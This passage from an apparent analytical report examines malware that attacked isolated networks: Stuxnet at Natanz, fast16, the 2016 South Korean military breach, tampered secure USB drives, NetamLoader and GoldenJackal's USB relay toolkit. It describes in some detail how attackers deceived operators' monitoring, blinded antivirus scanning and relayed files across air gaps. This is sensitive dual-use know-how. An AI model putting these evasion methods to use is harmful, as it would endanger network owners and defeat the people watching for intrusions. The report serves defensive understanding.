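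The code also monitored the centrifuges so that it could stop before the pressure rose enough to turn the gas solid. Otherwise, hundreds of centrifuges would have failed at once, and Iran's engineers would have found out why. The attackers apparently wanted to strain the rotors so that they would later break prematurely for no obvious reason.

The speed attack was cruder. It commanded the motors to run at up to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and then returned them to normal. About 27 days later, it commanded them to slow to 2 hertz and speed back up, over 50 minutes. An IR-1 rotor vibrates dangerously as it passes through certain speeds and may break each time.

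Albright and colleagues calculated that an IR-1 rotor breaks at between 1,400 and 1,432 hertz, so the malware's makers had evidently chosen their target frequency with care. But for most of the attack, the malware made the Vacon converters raise the frequency by only 0.3525 hertz a second, which adds about 317 hertz in 15 minutes. A centrifuge starting at its design speed of 1,064 hertz would have reached 1,381. Iran often ran its machines more slowly, at 1,007 hertz, and these would have reached only 1,324. Vibration would probably have broken some rotors as they sped up, while others would have survived.

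The analysts disagree about how this attack deceived the operators. Symantec reported that the malware replayed earlier speed readings to the monitoring software. Langner maintains that only the pressure attack used replay. In his account, the malware suspended the controller's normal program during the speed attack, so the memory that the display read from stopped updating. In either case, the operators would have seen a steady, normal speed. Stuxnet also hid its own code from any engineer who inspected the controller's program from an infected computer.

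Every instrument that could have exposed the attack received its data through a computer the attackers had already compromised. Langner observes that a technician in the hall who took off his ear protectors should have been able to hear the centrifuges slow down.

### How many centrifuges it destroyed

Stuxnet is usually estimated to have broken about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The estimate comes from Albright and colleagues, who compared the IAEA's quarterly reports. In November 2009 Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed, the most up to that time. By late January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in module A26, a total of 1,804 centrifuges. The analysts estimated that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around then and inferred that these had broken.

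IR-1 centrifuges often broke in normal operation, at a rate of up to ten per cent a year according to officials close to the IAEA. At that rate, a plant of that size would lose a little over 200 in three months, so losing 1,000 would be four or five times the normal rate. The trouble in module A26 also began soon after the first infections of June 2009. Twelve of its cascades were enriching uranium that month, ten in August and six in November.

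A bad batch of parts in A26 could also have caused the problems, although Albright and colleagues wondered why the parts would have taken so long to fail. The researchers could not confirm that the plant used the two makes of frequency converter that Stuxnet required. Langner, who had no doubt about the target, acknowledged in 2013 that nobody outside knew how many controllers the worm had infected, and that the problems could in theory have had another cause.

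Iranian officials gave lower figures, or none. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", while Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said his staff had caught the virus before it did harm. At the end of 2010, Langner's company, The Langner Group, expected the real total to be far higher than the institute's. The institute kept to about 1,000 in a February 2011 update. By October, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) was stating as fact that Stuxnet had destroyed that many and led Iran to turn off many more, though Iran had published no forensic evidence from the plant.

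These figures cover only the speed attack. The Institute for Science and International Security judged in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) that the pressure attack could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. For the same reason, nobody can count any centrifuges it damaged. McDonald and colleagues suspected that the pressure attack had fallen short of its makers' goals, since its makers later tried a different method.

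### Whether it was worth the effort

Iran kept producing enriched uranium after losing a tenth of its centrifuges. Hundreds of new machines soon arrived at Natanz, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011). Output of low-enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were breaking. In its February 2011 update, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, the institute concluded that the attack had delayed work at Natanz and slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the growth of the uranium stockpile.

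In his 2013 article *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that weapons like Stuxnet slightly increase the advantage strong states already have, and that their complexity makes attack harder and defence more feasible than people generally suppose. Many people had taken Stuxnet as proof that cyber weapons favour the weak over the strong and attackers over defenders. Lindsay reasoned that only a very capable state could have made the attack, which required an enormous effort for a small and temporary effect.

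Langner argues that the attackers never meant to wreck the plant. They could have broken thousands of centrifuges at once but took great care not to. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock, so he reckons that even total destruction would have set Iran back no more than two years, about as long as he estimates the quiet approach did. The code supports his account of the attackers' intention, but his two-year estimate is harder to accept because the stockpile kept growing.

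He also disputes that such attacks must be expensive. He estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the sabotage. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed could avoid that expense, and could save more by targeting standard equipment used in hundreds of power stations or chemical plants.

Another reply is that Iran had few centrifuges to spare. According to the Iran Times, the institute thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in all. Iran had installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakdowns, so another 1,000 would have been a substantial part of what was left. This is a fair point, but it depends on an uncertain estimate of Iran's supplies.

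Lucas Kello, who debated the question with Lindsay in *A Cyber Disagreement*, had argued in 2013 that sceptics were using the wrong measure. In his view, these weapons matter because they widen the range of harm states can do to each other short of war. This can be true even if the attack on Natanz accomplished little.

Lindsay's argument seems the more convincing one about Natanz itself. Ordinary explosives later did more damage than Stuxnet. A blast in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at the site, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. But much of Iran's resilience came from having thousands of spare centrifuges and a design that assumed they would break, and little of it came from the air gap. An owner with one irreplaceable machine would not have the same resilience.

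### Wrong answers instead of broken machines

In April 2026, researchers described older sabotage malware that, unlike Stuxnet, did not visibly break equipment. According to SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), its core components date from 2005, before any known version of Stuxnet, and it was built to falsify the results of high-precision calculations. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) soon confirmed this purpose and identified two target programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes, explosions and other violent events.

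Fast16 altered these programs as Windows read them from the disk. It took effect only in full simulations of high explosives, once the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec says it can reach 30 only under the shock of an implosion bomb. Above 30, the malware gradually reduced the calculated pressure. In one variant the reduction started at zero and would have reached 99% at a density of 60. If it grew linearly, a run that reached 33 would show about 90% of the true pressure, an error that might look like a flaw in the design. When Symantec tested a run of this kind, the simulated uranium compressed more than it should have.

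SentinelOne found that the malware could copy itself to other machines on the same network, so repeating a calculation on a second infected machine to check it would give the same wrong answer. The malware was designed to stay inside that network, and it would not install itself where it found certain security products.

It came with rules for up to ten builds of the two programs, so its makers probably tracked the victims' software for years. In one case they added rules for an older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that users may have noticed something strange and gone back to the old version, which the attackers then targeted too, but it calls this evidence anecdotal.

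It remains unknown who fast16's victims were, how it reached them and whether their computers were isolated, so it can't be counted as a breach of an air gap. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and says it was used against Iran. The targeting makes that plausible, since SentinelOne points to public reports linking LS-DYNA to Iranian weapons research. The name fast16 also appears in leaked NSA files, in a list of drivers that the agency's hackers used to identify other programs they might come across and decide whether to leave them alone. None of this proves who wrote it. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis of the tampering code, says only that a state origin is plausible.

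Spare parts protect against breakdowns but not against silent errors. When a machine fails, its owner knows roughly when it happened and can start looking for the cause, whereas a wrong result that looks reasonable gets used in later designs. If the owner eventually finds the malware, every result since the infection is in doubt, and the owner may not know when that was. Sabotage of AI training raises the same concern, because training is also a long calculation whose result is hard to check by eye.

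The most reliable check is a physical experiment, or a second calculation on a computer that has never shared a network, a drive or a copy of the software with the first. Scanning for known malware would have helped little. Someone had uploaded fast16's main file to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, almost ten years before SentinelOne explained what it did, and hardly any antivirus products flagged it. Stuxnet 0.5 had been on the same service since 2007, and the industry took about six years to recognise it.

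## South Korea's military intranet in 2016 and attacks through security products

Antivirus products failed to recognise fast16 and Stuxnet 0.5, but they can also give attackers a way into a network. In 2016 attackers compromised an antivirus server belonging to South Korea's military, got into its closed intranet and reportedly took 235 gigabytes of data, including plans for a war with North Korea. South Korea's defence ministry blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

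Antivirus software is useful to an attacker because it runs on almost every computer in an organisation, has wide powers over each one, and regularly accepts new files from a central server to stay up to date. On an isolated network, someone loads those files onto an internal server that all the other machines trust. People trust encrypted USB drives and update tools in much the same way, and attackers have targeted the drives and probably the update tools too.

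### The antivirus server

Kim Jin-pyo, an opposition lawmaker, disclosed the breach of South Korea's military cyber command at the start of October 2016, according to Security Affairs' *South Korea's military cyber command was hacked last month*. South Korea had created the command in 2010 to protect its forces from hackers. The attackers exploited a flaw in what officials called a "vaccine routing server", "vaccine" being the usual Korean word for antivirus software. Arsene (2016) reported in *South Korea Cyber Command Hacked via "Vaccine Routing Server"* that around 20,000 military computers were connected to the server.

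Officials at first said that the attack had not affected any computers on the intranet. They added that data theft was unlikely because the intranet had no connection to the server, as IT Security Guru's *South Korean military cyber command hacked by injecting malicious codes* (2016) reported. According to Stars and Stripes' *N. Korea suspected of hacking S. Korean military's cyber command* (2016), the military had previously said that its internal network was safe from breaches because it was separate from the internet.

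In December the ministry changed its account and said an investigation had found a leak of military data, "including confidential information", that appeared to be North Korea's work, according to IBTimes UK's *South Korean defence ministry's cyber wing attacked by suspected North Korean hackers*. IT Security Guru's *North Korea hacks South's military cyber command* (2016) summarises a BBC interview in which a military spokesman said it wasn't clear exactly what data the attackers had reached. Investigators had by then counted 3,200 infected computers, including 700 linked to the intranet, according to an Arab Times report based on Yonhap, the South Korean news agency. The malware had also reached a computer used by the defence minister, Han Min-koo.

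The October reassurance shows how an air gap can mislead its owner. Before establishing whether the intranet was clean, officials concluded that it was because of how the network was supposed to be built, but it had not been built that way.

### The accidental bridge

The fullest public account of how the attackers reached the intranet comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised by Business Insider. The attackers first broke into a South Korean cybersecurity company and hid malware in its software, which the military used on its computers. The military kept its intranet separate from its internet-connected network, but one computer was plugged into both. Rhee Cheol-hee, a lawmaker on parliament's defence committee, called the connection "a ridiculous mistake".

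Yonhap, as carried by Arab Times, reported that the attackers entered through a server at the armed forces' main information centre, which was linked to the systems of the army, navy and air force. Rhee later named the Defense Integrated Data Center, which is probably the same place. Yonhap also suggested that the attackers might have exploited a weakness in how users reached the internal network from outside. This could be a vaguer description of the same link, or an early theory that the investigators dropped.

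The ministry accepted that the link should never have existed. It blamed "administrative carelessness and violation of regulation", according to Softpedia's *South Korea's military network hacked by North Korea*. It is less clear why somebody made the connection. A plausible guess is that it was a shortcut for delivering antivirus updates, which are tedious to carry across by hand.

The regulations relied heavily on individual staff. According to Softpedia, employees could connect military computers to the internet only if the machines held no classified information, and they had to remove all data when they finished their work. Such a rule fails whenever somebody forgets to follow it, so some of the stolen documents may have come from internet-connected computers that staff had not wiped, without ever crossing the bridge between the intranet and the internet.

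The bridge gave the attackers a live connection to the closed network, which those behind Agent.btz and Stuxnet had lacked. The attackers reportedly had full remote control of the infected systems, so they could explore them, choose what to take and send it out over the internet. If the theft lasted about eight weeks, the 235 gigabytes left at an average of roughly four gigabytes a day, which would hardly stand out in the traffic of a large data centre.

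A bridge of this kind is also easy to overlook. Connecting the networks by mistake doesn't disrupt anyone's work and may make it easier, so users have no reason to complain. The owner can find the bridge only by tracing what each machine is connected to or by trying to send data across from the other side. This is a big job in a network with tens of thousands of computers, and missing a single machine can leave the networks connected.

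Attackers can sometimes create the link between networks themselves. Kaspersky's *APT trends report Q3 2024* describes PassiveNeuron, an espionage campaign against government bodies in Latin America and East Asia. The attackers took over internal servers and used them as relays, in some cases creating virtual networks through which they could steal files from machines isolated from the internet. Those machines must still have had some connection to the servers, so they were not strictly air-gapped, though their owners may well have thought they were.

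### What the attackers took

In October 2016 officials believed the attackers had taken nothing, but in December they admitted that some documents had been lost. They declined to give details, saying this might help North Korea. According to a Reuters story carried by Stabroek News, the ministry's investigators formally blamed the North in May 2017 but again did not disclose what kind of information it had obtained.

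Rhee gave the figure of 235 gigabytes in October 2017. Reuters reported that he was citing unnamed defence officials. He told CNN that his information came from the defence ministry, according to WTKR's *North Korean hackers ‘steal US-South Korea war plans’* (2017). *Chosun Ilbo*, cited by Courthouse News, reported that the ministry had given the figure in documents answering his request for information. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)* states that South Korean officials confirmed the theft of more than 200 gigabytes. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the public learned the figure from a lawmaker describing what the ministry had told him. Still, he had good access and little obvious reason to invent it.

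Rhee said the stolen files included two operational plans. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea stole classified data* describes Plan 5015 as the latest US and South Korean plan for all-out war, reportedly with detailed procedures for killing the North's leaders, and Plan 3100 as the South's response to local provocations. Officials had not identified 80% of the stolen data, according to Business Insider's *North Korean hackers may have stolen secret US-South Korean war plans*. So a year after the breach, the ministry apparently knew the contents of only about 47 of the 235 stolen gigabytes.

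In December 2016 the investigators said the attackers had not stolen the information saved on the server system through which they entered, which contradicts Rhee's statement that the files came from the data centre. The documents might have been on individual computers that the attackers reached through the server, or the investigators might have found more later. The second explanation is quite plausible because the investigators had a record of revising their findings upwards.

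The dates are also slightly inconsistent. The malware was on the affected systems from August. Softpedia dates the break-in to 23 September and notes that nobody knew why the attackers had waited, but the ministry's documents reportedly place thefts in both August and September. The attackers may have worked quietly from August and been noticed only when they spread the malware much more widely in late September, in which case the intrusion lasted seven or eight weeks.

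South Korea's official attribution of the intrusion to North Korea rests on the findings of South Korean investigators. North Korea had an obvious motive, and the South had previously accused it of hacking banks and media companies. But outsiders have had little technical evidence to check, so the attribution is best treated as likely rather than confirmed.

### Secure USB drives and the Tick group

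After Agent.btz, a government might reasonably ban ordinary USB drives from its isolated networks and allow only an approved, encrypted model. In South Korea, certain organisations may use only drives that have passed a government audit, and the unification ministry's guidelines require the security officer to have the National Intelligence Service check a product before anyone introduces it. These rules keep out much ordinary malware, but they also let attackers work out which drive people will carry into the most sensitive rooms.

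Tick, an espionage group that SecurityWeek's *China-linked Hackers Targeting Air-Gapped Systems* describes as probably based in China, seems to have reasoned this way. *Tick Group Weaponized Secure USB Drives to Target Air-Gapped Critical Systems*, by Unit 42, the research team of the US security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a program the team named SymonLoader. The team found it in January 2018, hidden in a doctored copy of a Japanese program for playing the board game Go. Once installed, SymonLoader waited for the user to plug in one particular secure drive, made by a South Korean company that supplies the military, police and government agencies. It then read an encrypted program from the end of the drive, outside the area where ordinary files are visible, and ran it.

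SymonLoader also wrote the computer's name and the local time back onto the drive. This record would have let anyone who later recovered the drive see where the hidden program had run. Agent.btz's log file could have served the same purpose.

The scheme required the loader to be on the computer already, probably because a user had installed a doctored program, and the drive to carry the other half. Tick had experience delivering loaders this way. Unit 42 found four Korean programs that the group had doctored to deliver a different loader. Two were encryption tools, so people trying to improve their security could have installed the malware.

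The report's evidence does not fully support its title. The researchers had the loader, but neither a tampered drive nor the program it was supposed to contain. They did not know whether Tick had reached the drives at the factory or afterwards, and they called their account of the attack a hypothesis. They identified no victim, and they thought Tick had used the malware years earlier and was no longer doing so. SymonLoader shows that somebody expected to find hidden code on these drives, but not that a tampered drive ever entered an isolated network.

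The stronger of Unit 42's two main reasons for suspecting an isolated target is that SymonLoader took its next stage from a USB drive, whereas Tick's usual loader downloaded it from the internet. A group that could rely on an internet connection would have had little reason to use a USB drive. SymonLoader also ran only on Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which the researchers took as a sign of offline machines that nobody had updated. This is weaker evidence because SymonLoader's timestamp is from September 2012, when Microsoft still supported both systems and many ordinary offices ran XP.

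### TetrisPhantom and GoSerpent

A later case has much stronger evidence of tampering. In early 2023 Kaspersky found that attackers had compromised a secure drive used by government organisations in an Asia-Pacific country. Kaspersky (2023) named the campaign TetrisPhantom and saw no clear overlap with any known group.

These drives have an encrypted section that users can open only with a passphrase and a special program. The program is stored on the unencrypted part of the drive. According to Kaspersky's *APT trends report Q3 2023*, the attackers injected code into this program so that it loaded malware onto each new computer where a user ran it. Other modules collected files, ran commands and passed the stolen material to other machines, using the same drive or others of the same type.

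Encryption protects the files if somebody loses the drive, but not if somebody has tampered with the access program, because the user runs that program and types in the passphrase. The attackers didn't need autorun or a flaw in Windows, since the user had to start the program to open the files. A guard who checked the drive at the door would have seen the approved model with the usual software on it. Only comparing the program with a clean copy, or using a scanner that recognised the added code, would have exposed the change.

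Kaspersky states that the malware copied itself through the secure drives to reach other air-gapped systems. Its published summaries describe the modules' capabilities and mention a small number of victims, but do not trace an infection to a particular isolated computer. Kaspersky's researchers do seem to have seen the tampered software and the collecting tools in real attacks. The government used these drives to move files physically between computers, which strongly suggests that the malware reached isolated machines, but how much it took from them is unknown.

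A second case, in 2024, involved a drive that a Southeast Asian government body had developed itself. Attackers had again tampered with the access program, this time adding code that stole files from the encrypted section and spread to other drives of the same type. According to Kaspersky's 2024 report, this code bore little resemblance to the code TetrisPhantom had put into UTetris, the access program for the first drive. Either TetrisPhantom had rewritten its tools or a second group had come up with the same idea.

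In July 2026 Kaspersky suggested that TetrisPhantom might also be behind GoSerpent, malware used against government and diplomatic bodies in Southeast Asia. The company based this on similar victims, capabilities and methods, and said it was still investigating. These similarities are weaker evidence than shared code, because two espionage groups interested in the same region could easily have all three in common.

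GoSerpent has so far shown no sign of crossing an air gap. According to Kaspersky's *GoSerpent*, it receives commands from servers on the internet. The attackers used it to install a tool that gathered Word, PDF and Excel files, and others that stole passwords. They let the collecting tool run for weeks, then returned in May 2026 and moved the files out through shared network folders. Their software could also relay traffic through a chain of infected computers, which might let them reach machines with no internet connection of their own, but it could not reach a machine with no network link at all. If TetrisPhantom is responsible, the group probably uses tampered drives only when ordinary network intrusion won't work.

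### NetamLoader and the update path

An isolated computer can go for long periods without USB drives, but it needs updates to stay secure. On 29 October 2026, Kaspersky described a case in which attackers may have used updates to get in. Antoniuk (2026), in *Hackers target government Windows systems in Asia with new malware*, reports that the company had detected malware called NetamLoader on one computer in the first half of the year. The computer apparently ran a customised edition of Windows 10 that only government organisations in one Asian country use, though Kaspersky did not name the country.

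Antipov (2026) explains in *В Windows 10 для госучреждений нашли вредонос NetamLoader, замаскированный под легальные обновления* that the Windows edition was identified partly from a folder belonging to an update component. The malware also deleted particular entries from that component's logs, so its makers knew this unusual system well, although they could have learned about it by studying a copy.

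Kaspersky found the malware in a package in the folder where Windows keeps downloaded updates. Only one of the package's seven files contained malicious code, according to The Hacker News' *NetamLoader Malware Targets Government Windows 10 Systems in Asia via .NET Injection* (2026). Four were genuine parts of Patch My PC, a tool administrators use to manage updates, and the package also included a component signed by Microsoft. The attackers had altered the accompanying settings so that these legitimate programs would load the hidden code. Kaspersky's first inspection found nothing malicious, and anyone who checked the programs' signatures one at a time would probably have approved them too.

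Once running, NetamLoader interfered with the Windows feature that passes scripts to antivirus software, so every scan came back clean. It then waited 20 to 40 minutes before contacting its server. If it got no valid response, it tried again about a day later.

The researchers suspect a supply-chain attack because of where the package was and what it contained. They did not see how it arrived and could not say whether anyone had compromised the government's update system. They found no evidence of a breach at Patch My PC, according to Haber Şefi's *Kaspersky GReAT, Asya’da yalnızca devlet kurumlarının kullandığı Windows sistemini hedef alan*. A more ordinary possibility is that an intruder who already controlled the computer put the package in the update folder to make it look like an update. These explanations are hard to tell apart with only one known victim. A compromised update server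 would normally infect many machines, but Kaspersky sees only those that run its software and can report back, and the attackers may have chosen a single target.

The infected computer probably was not air-gapped, since Kaspersky learned of the infection through its telemetry and the malware was configured to contact a server on the internet. Behind a true air gap, the copy Kaspersky examined would have kept trying to connect about once a day and failing. It would have achieved little, because its main function was to fetch and run more code. But the same route could have delivered a self-contained program like Stuxnet.

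### Trusted tools inside an isolated network

Each security product installed on an isolated network creates a trusted path from the outside, which runs from the vendor through whoever carries in the updates to every machine that accepts them. Even an owner who controls access well depends on the vendor's security, as South Korea's military did. AI defence tools installed on an isolated network would add another such path.

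Isolated networks still need security tools. Without a scanner, even a common worm like Agent.btz could circulate for years, and without updates, known flaws would stay open to any intruder. Kaspersky's antivirus software first detected the odd settings file that led to NetamLoader. Kaspersky has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its product did find something that the operating system's built-in protections had let through.

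Network owners can make these attacks harder. The NetamLoader findings came with advice to verify the source of every update package, watch update folders for unexpected programs and let outside management tools run only from approved locations. Owners could also test each update on a few spare machines before installing it everywhere, although malware that waits for one particular system or drive may do nothing during the test. Checking a package's source won't catch a malicious update if the attackers are already inside the security company, as they reportedly were in the South Korean case, because the update does come from the vendor.

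## GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper, two USB toolkits built to cross the gap

TetrisPhantom relied on one particular secure drive, but ordinary USB drives also work if people carry them back and forth often enough. The most detailed public account of this method covers GoldenJackal, an espionage group that has targeted government and diplomatic bodies in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia since at least 2019. In October 2024, ESET published an analysis of two toolsets, one it had detected in August 2019 at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus and a newer one from a government organisation in an EU country.

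Ruby Jumper, a North Korean campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025, used a toolkit that works much like GoldenJackal's. The published evidence does not establish that GoldenJackal breached air-gapped systems, although news reports have said it did. There is even less evidence of a breach by Ruby Jumper.

### Four journeys by USB drive

The embassy tools are a connected toolkit, meaning they need an infected computer with internet access to act as a relay. The main tool, GoldenDealer, runs on both sides of the air gap and passes programs and information between them. GoldenHowl is a backdoor for controlling the internet-connected computer, and GoldenRobo collects files and sends them to the attackers.

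ESET's reconstruction begins with GoldenDealer and an unidentified worm already on the connected computer. From there, stealing a file from an isolated computer requires carrying a USB drive between the two at least four times.

1. **In, with the infection.** The user plugs a USB drive into the connected computer, and the worm copies itself and GoldenDealer onto it. The worm probably hides a real folder on the drive and takes over its name and icon. The user carries the drive to the isolated computer, plugs it in and clicks on the false folder, which installs GoldenDealer.
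2. **Out, with a description.** GoldenDealer saves details of the isolated computer on the drive, including its version of Windows, its programs and which users have administrator rights. The user plugs the drive back into the connected computer, and the copy of GoldenDealer there sends the details to the attackers' server.
3. **In, with chosen programs.** The server replies with one or more programs for the isolated computer, and GoldenDealer hides them on the drive. The user only has to plug it into the isolated computer again, because GoldenDealer is already running there and starts the programs itself.
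4. **Out, with the files.** The user brings the drive back once more, now with stolen documents on it, and GoldenRobo sends them to the attackers.

The user's only mistake is clicking on the false folder during the first journey. After that, the user is just moving a drive between two computers, as the job requires. Training people to be careful with strange files would have had one chance to stop the attack, and the file looked like the user's own folder. Agent.btz didn't even need a click, because Windows ran it automatically.

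The attackers could also choose which computers ran each program. GoldenDealer gives each infected computer an ID number based on the user's name and a disk's serial number, and every program from the server comes with a list of the computers that should run it, identified by these numbers. One USB drive could therefore carry different programs for several isolated computers. Each computer runs a given program only once.

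### Slow control that depends on habit

On the connected computer, GoldenDealer tested for an internet connection every 15 minutes and contacted the attackers' server every 30. The isolated computer still received nothing until somebody carried a USB drive to it.

Suppose an employee takes the drive to the isolated computer every Monday morning and brings it back the same afternoon. The attackers receive a description of that computer on the first Monday. Their programs reach it on the second, and the first stolen files come out that afternoon at the earliest. If a program searches the wrong folder, the attackers can't deliver a corrected version until the third Monday. On the connected computer, by contrast, they could set GoldenHowl to contact its server every hour or more often.

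GoldenDealer's code would have added further delay, because it copies programs to a drive when the user plugs it in. If the server's reply arrived after that, the new programs probably weren't copied until the user next plugged the drive into the connected computer.

GoldenDealer also leaves a small mark on each drive, a different one on each side of the gap, and exchanges files only through drives that have both marks. ESET doesn't explain why, but it's probably because most drives in an office never go near an isolated computer, and putting hidden programs on all of them would only increase the risk of discovery. The drawback for the attackers is that a new drive can't deliver programs on its first trip in, so an employee who replaced the usual drive would delay them by a round trip.

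GoldenRobo was also selective, taking documents, images, archives, encryption keys and certificates but skipping anything more than seven days old. If a drive sat in the isolated room for a fortnight and the copied files kept their original dates, some might have been too old to collect by the time the drive came out.

The attackers could not speed up this process. They needed someone who regularly moved files in both directions, reused the same drives and opened folders by clicking on them, as many people do. If an embassy had destroyed every drive after one trip in, the description of its isolated computer would never have got out, and the attackers could not have sent programs chosen for that computer.

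### What ESET saw at the embassy

ESET saw GoldenDealer start GoldenHowl on a computer with internet access, and also saw GoldenRobo running on the connected side. GoldenRobo contained a web address with an identifier specific to this victim, so the attackers had built that copy for the embassy alone. Half of GoldenDealer's code for handling drives is meant for computers without internet access, so the group presumably expected to find some.

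However, ESET does not know how the attackers first got into the connected computer. It never found the worm or the program that copied files from the isolated computer onto the drive, though it reasons that such a program must have existed.

Other attacks by the group suggest how the first two might have worked. Securelist published the first public description of GoldenJackal in May 2023, though Kaspersky had been monitoring the group since 2020. GoldenJackal used a fake Skype installer in 2020. In June 2022 it used a Word document that looked like a circular about officers decorated by Pakistan's government. The document exploited a Windows flaw that had first been described publicly only days earlier. Neither the installer nor the document has any known connection to the embassy.

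ESET bases its account of the false folder on JackalWorm, a program in the group's later toolsets. JackalWorm replaces the most recently changed folder on a drive with a copy of itself. When the user clicks the copy, it also opens the real folder, so the user sees the expected files and has little reason to be suspicious. But according to Securelist, JackalWorm appeared only in the second half of 2022 and still seemed to be in testing. ESET is therefore inferring the click at the embassy from a program that Kaspersky first noticed three years later. The inference is reasonable because the group would probably reuse a trick that worked, but nobody has recovered the 2019 version.

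ESET reports no evidence that GoldenDealer ran on an isolated computer. Such evidence might have survived in a file where GoldenDealer stores descriptions of infected computers. On the connected computer, this file would have included any isolated computers whose descriptions had come back by USB drive. ESET explains the file's purpose but does not report finding an isolated computer in it.

GoldenRobo's presence doesn't show whether malware got into the isolated computer either. It searched every drive attached to the connected computer, so it would have taken recent documents that staff themselves had copied from the isolated one.

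Public knowledge of the group may be incomplete for another reason. Kaspersky found that the group had installed some of its programs only on computers without Kaspersky's software, perhaps to avoid detection. If the group did the same with other companies' products, each company would see a different part of the group's work.

### The second toolkit

ESET found GoldenJackal's newer tools in May 2022 at a national government organisation in an EU country, and attacks on the organisation continued until March 2024. The embassy tools have not been found anywhere else. ESET considers it unusual for one group to build and deploy two toolkits for air-gapped systems within five years.

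The newer toolkit gave infected computers different jobs, including collecting files. One component that did this, GoldenUsbCopy, waited for a user to plug in a USB drive and copied documents from it into an encrypted file on the computer. GoldenUsbGo, apparently a later version, took recent documents of up to 20 megabytes and any file, regardless of age or size, with a word such as "pass", "login" or "key" in its name.

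Other computers acted as local servers that stored files and passed them on. A program called GoldenBlacklist fetched stolen email from one of these, kept only messages with attachments, and threw out any from a list of uninteresting addresses, many of which sent newsletters and press releases. ESET points out that the attackers must have been operating for some time to build such a list.

In the last step, GoldenMailer sent the stolen files as email attachments through Microsoft's Outlook servers, and GoldenDrive uploaded them to Google Drive. ESET noticed that GoldenMailer's settings file had come from another computer on the local network, and assumes that the stolen files had too.

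Under this arrangement, the computers with the most interesting files never have to contact the outside world. The computer that does connect uses only services that many offices use every day, and ESET found no server addresses belonging to the attackers in the parts it analysed. Porolli (2024), in *Mind the (air) gap*, a summary of a conference talk on the research, sees the design as a sign of how far the group went to hide its activities and their origin. The design would also work well in an organisation where only some network zones can reach the internet.

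GoldenAce is the part most relevant to a true air gap. It puts a program on a USB drive and, when the drive comes back, retrieves whatever the program gathered. ESET says GoldenAce could be used against air-gapped systems but, unlike GoldenDealer, was not built specifically for that. The drive letters it checks can also refer to shared network folders, so it may have spread over the network as well as on USB drives carried by hand.

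With GoldenAce, a USB drive would need to make only two trips to an isolated computer and back, one in and one out, because the toolkit sends its program without waiting for a description of the computer. But the attackers would have to decide in advance what to look for. The program also deleted itself from the computer after running, so someone would probably have had to click on a fake folder again for each new collection. ESET never saw the program's contents but thinks it probably collected files.

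### Whether GoldenJackal breached an air gap

Much of the press reported the breaches as fact. Help Net Security ran the headline *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe*, and SoS-VO's *European Government Air-Gapped Systems Breached Using Custom Malware* records an almost identical one from BleepingComputer. TechRadar wrote that the attackers had stolen data from the air-gapped machines. SecurityWeek was more careful about whether the malware had crossed the gap, describing it as "targeting" such systems, but it too reported that the group used the malware to collect and send out sensitive information in both cases.

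In its press release, ESET says that the attackers used tools "capable of targeting air-gapped systems" and managed to deploy two toolsets designed to compromise such systems. Both statements can be true even if no isolated computer was ever infected, because the attackers could have deployed the tools on connected computers without anyone ever carrying the USB drive to an isolated one. ESET contributed to the confusion by heading a section of its technical report "Breaching air-gapped systems".

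The code shows only what the toolkit could do. Proof of a breach would be something like an infected isolated computer, a drive with that computer's details on it, or an admission by the owner. The Pentagon and South Korea's defence ministry eventually admitted that malware had got into their closed networks. ESET has not named GoldenJackal's two victims, and neither is publicly known to have made such an admission.

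A breach at the embassy still seems more likely than not. According to ESET, the group targeted air-gapped systems there, and it had built and installed a relay with no other obvious use. But within a few weeks it was running different tools on the same computers, including JackalControl, which receives commands over the internet. Perhaps the relay had already served its purpose, or perhaps nobody had carried the drive and the attackers settled for data from the connected computers. ESET detected the group's tools at the embassy again in July 2021, which at least suggests that the group still considered the embassy a worthwhile target.

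The case for a breach in the EU country is weaker. The newer toolkit was clearly running in the organisation's network, and some of its parts took files from USB drives. But the only part that could plausibly have reached an isolated computer was not specifically built to do so, and nobody has shown that any of the stolen files came from such a computer.

### A weak clue to the authors

Nobody has publicly tied GoldenJackal to a particular state. ESET offers one clue, the name "transport_http", which GoldenHowl's developers gave to the part that communicates with their server. Two other espionage groups, Turla and MoustachedBouncer, typically use the same expression, and ESET thinks this may indicate that the developers speak Russian. ESET rightly gives the clue little weight, since "transport" is an ordinary word in networking.

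Securelist had found other similarities to Turla. Both groups gave victims' computers ID numbers in a partly similar way, ran operations through hacked WordPress websites and sought the same kinds of targets. One computer had a Turla program on it two months before GoldenJackal infected it. Kaspersky's researchers still had low confidence in a connection, because other groups also use hacked WordPress sites and the code similarity involved a single function that anyone could have copied, possibly to put the blame on Turla.

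Two companies found different clues pointing the same way, which makes the clues somewhat more credible. But Porolli still called attribution to a particular state "quite elusive", and these clues support at most a suspicion.

### Ruby Jumper's relay and its spreading part

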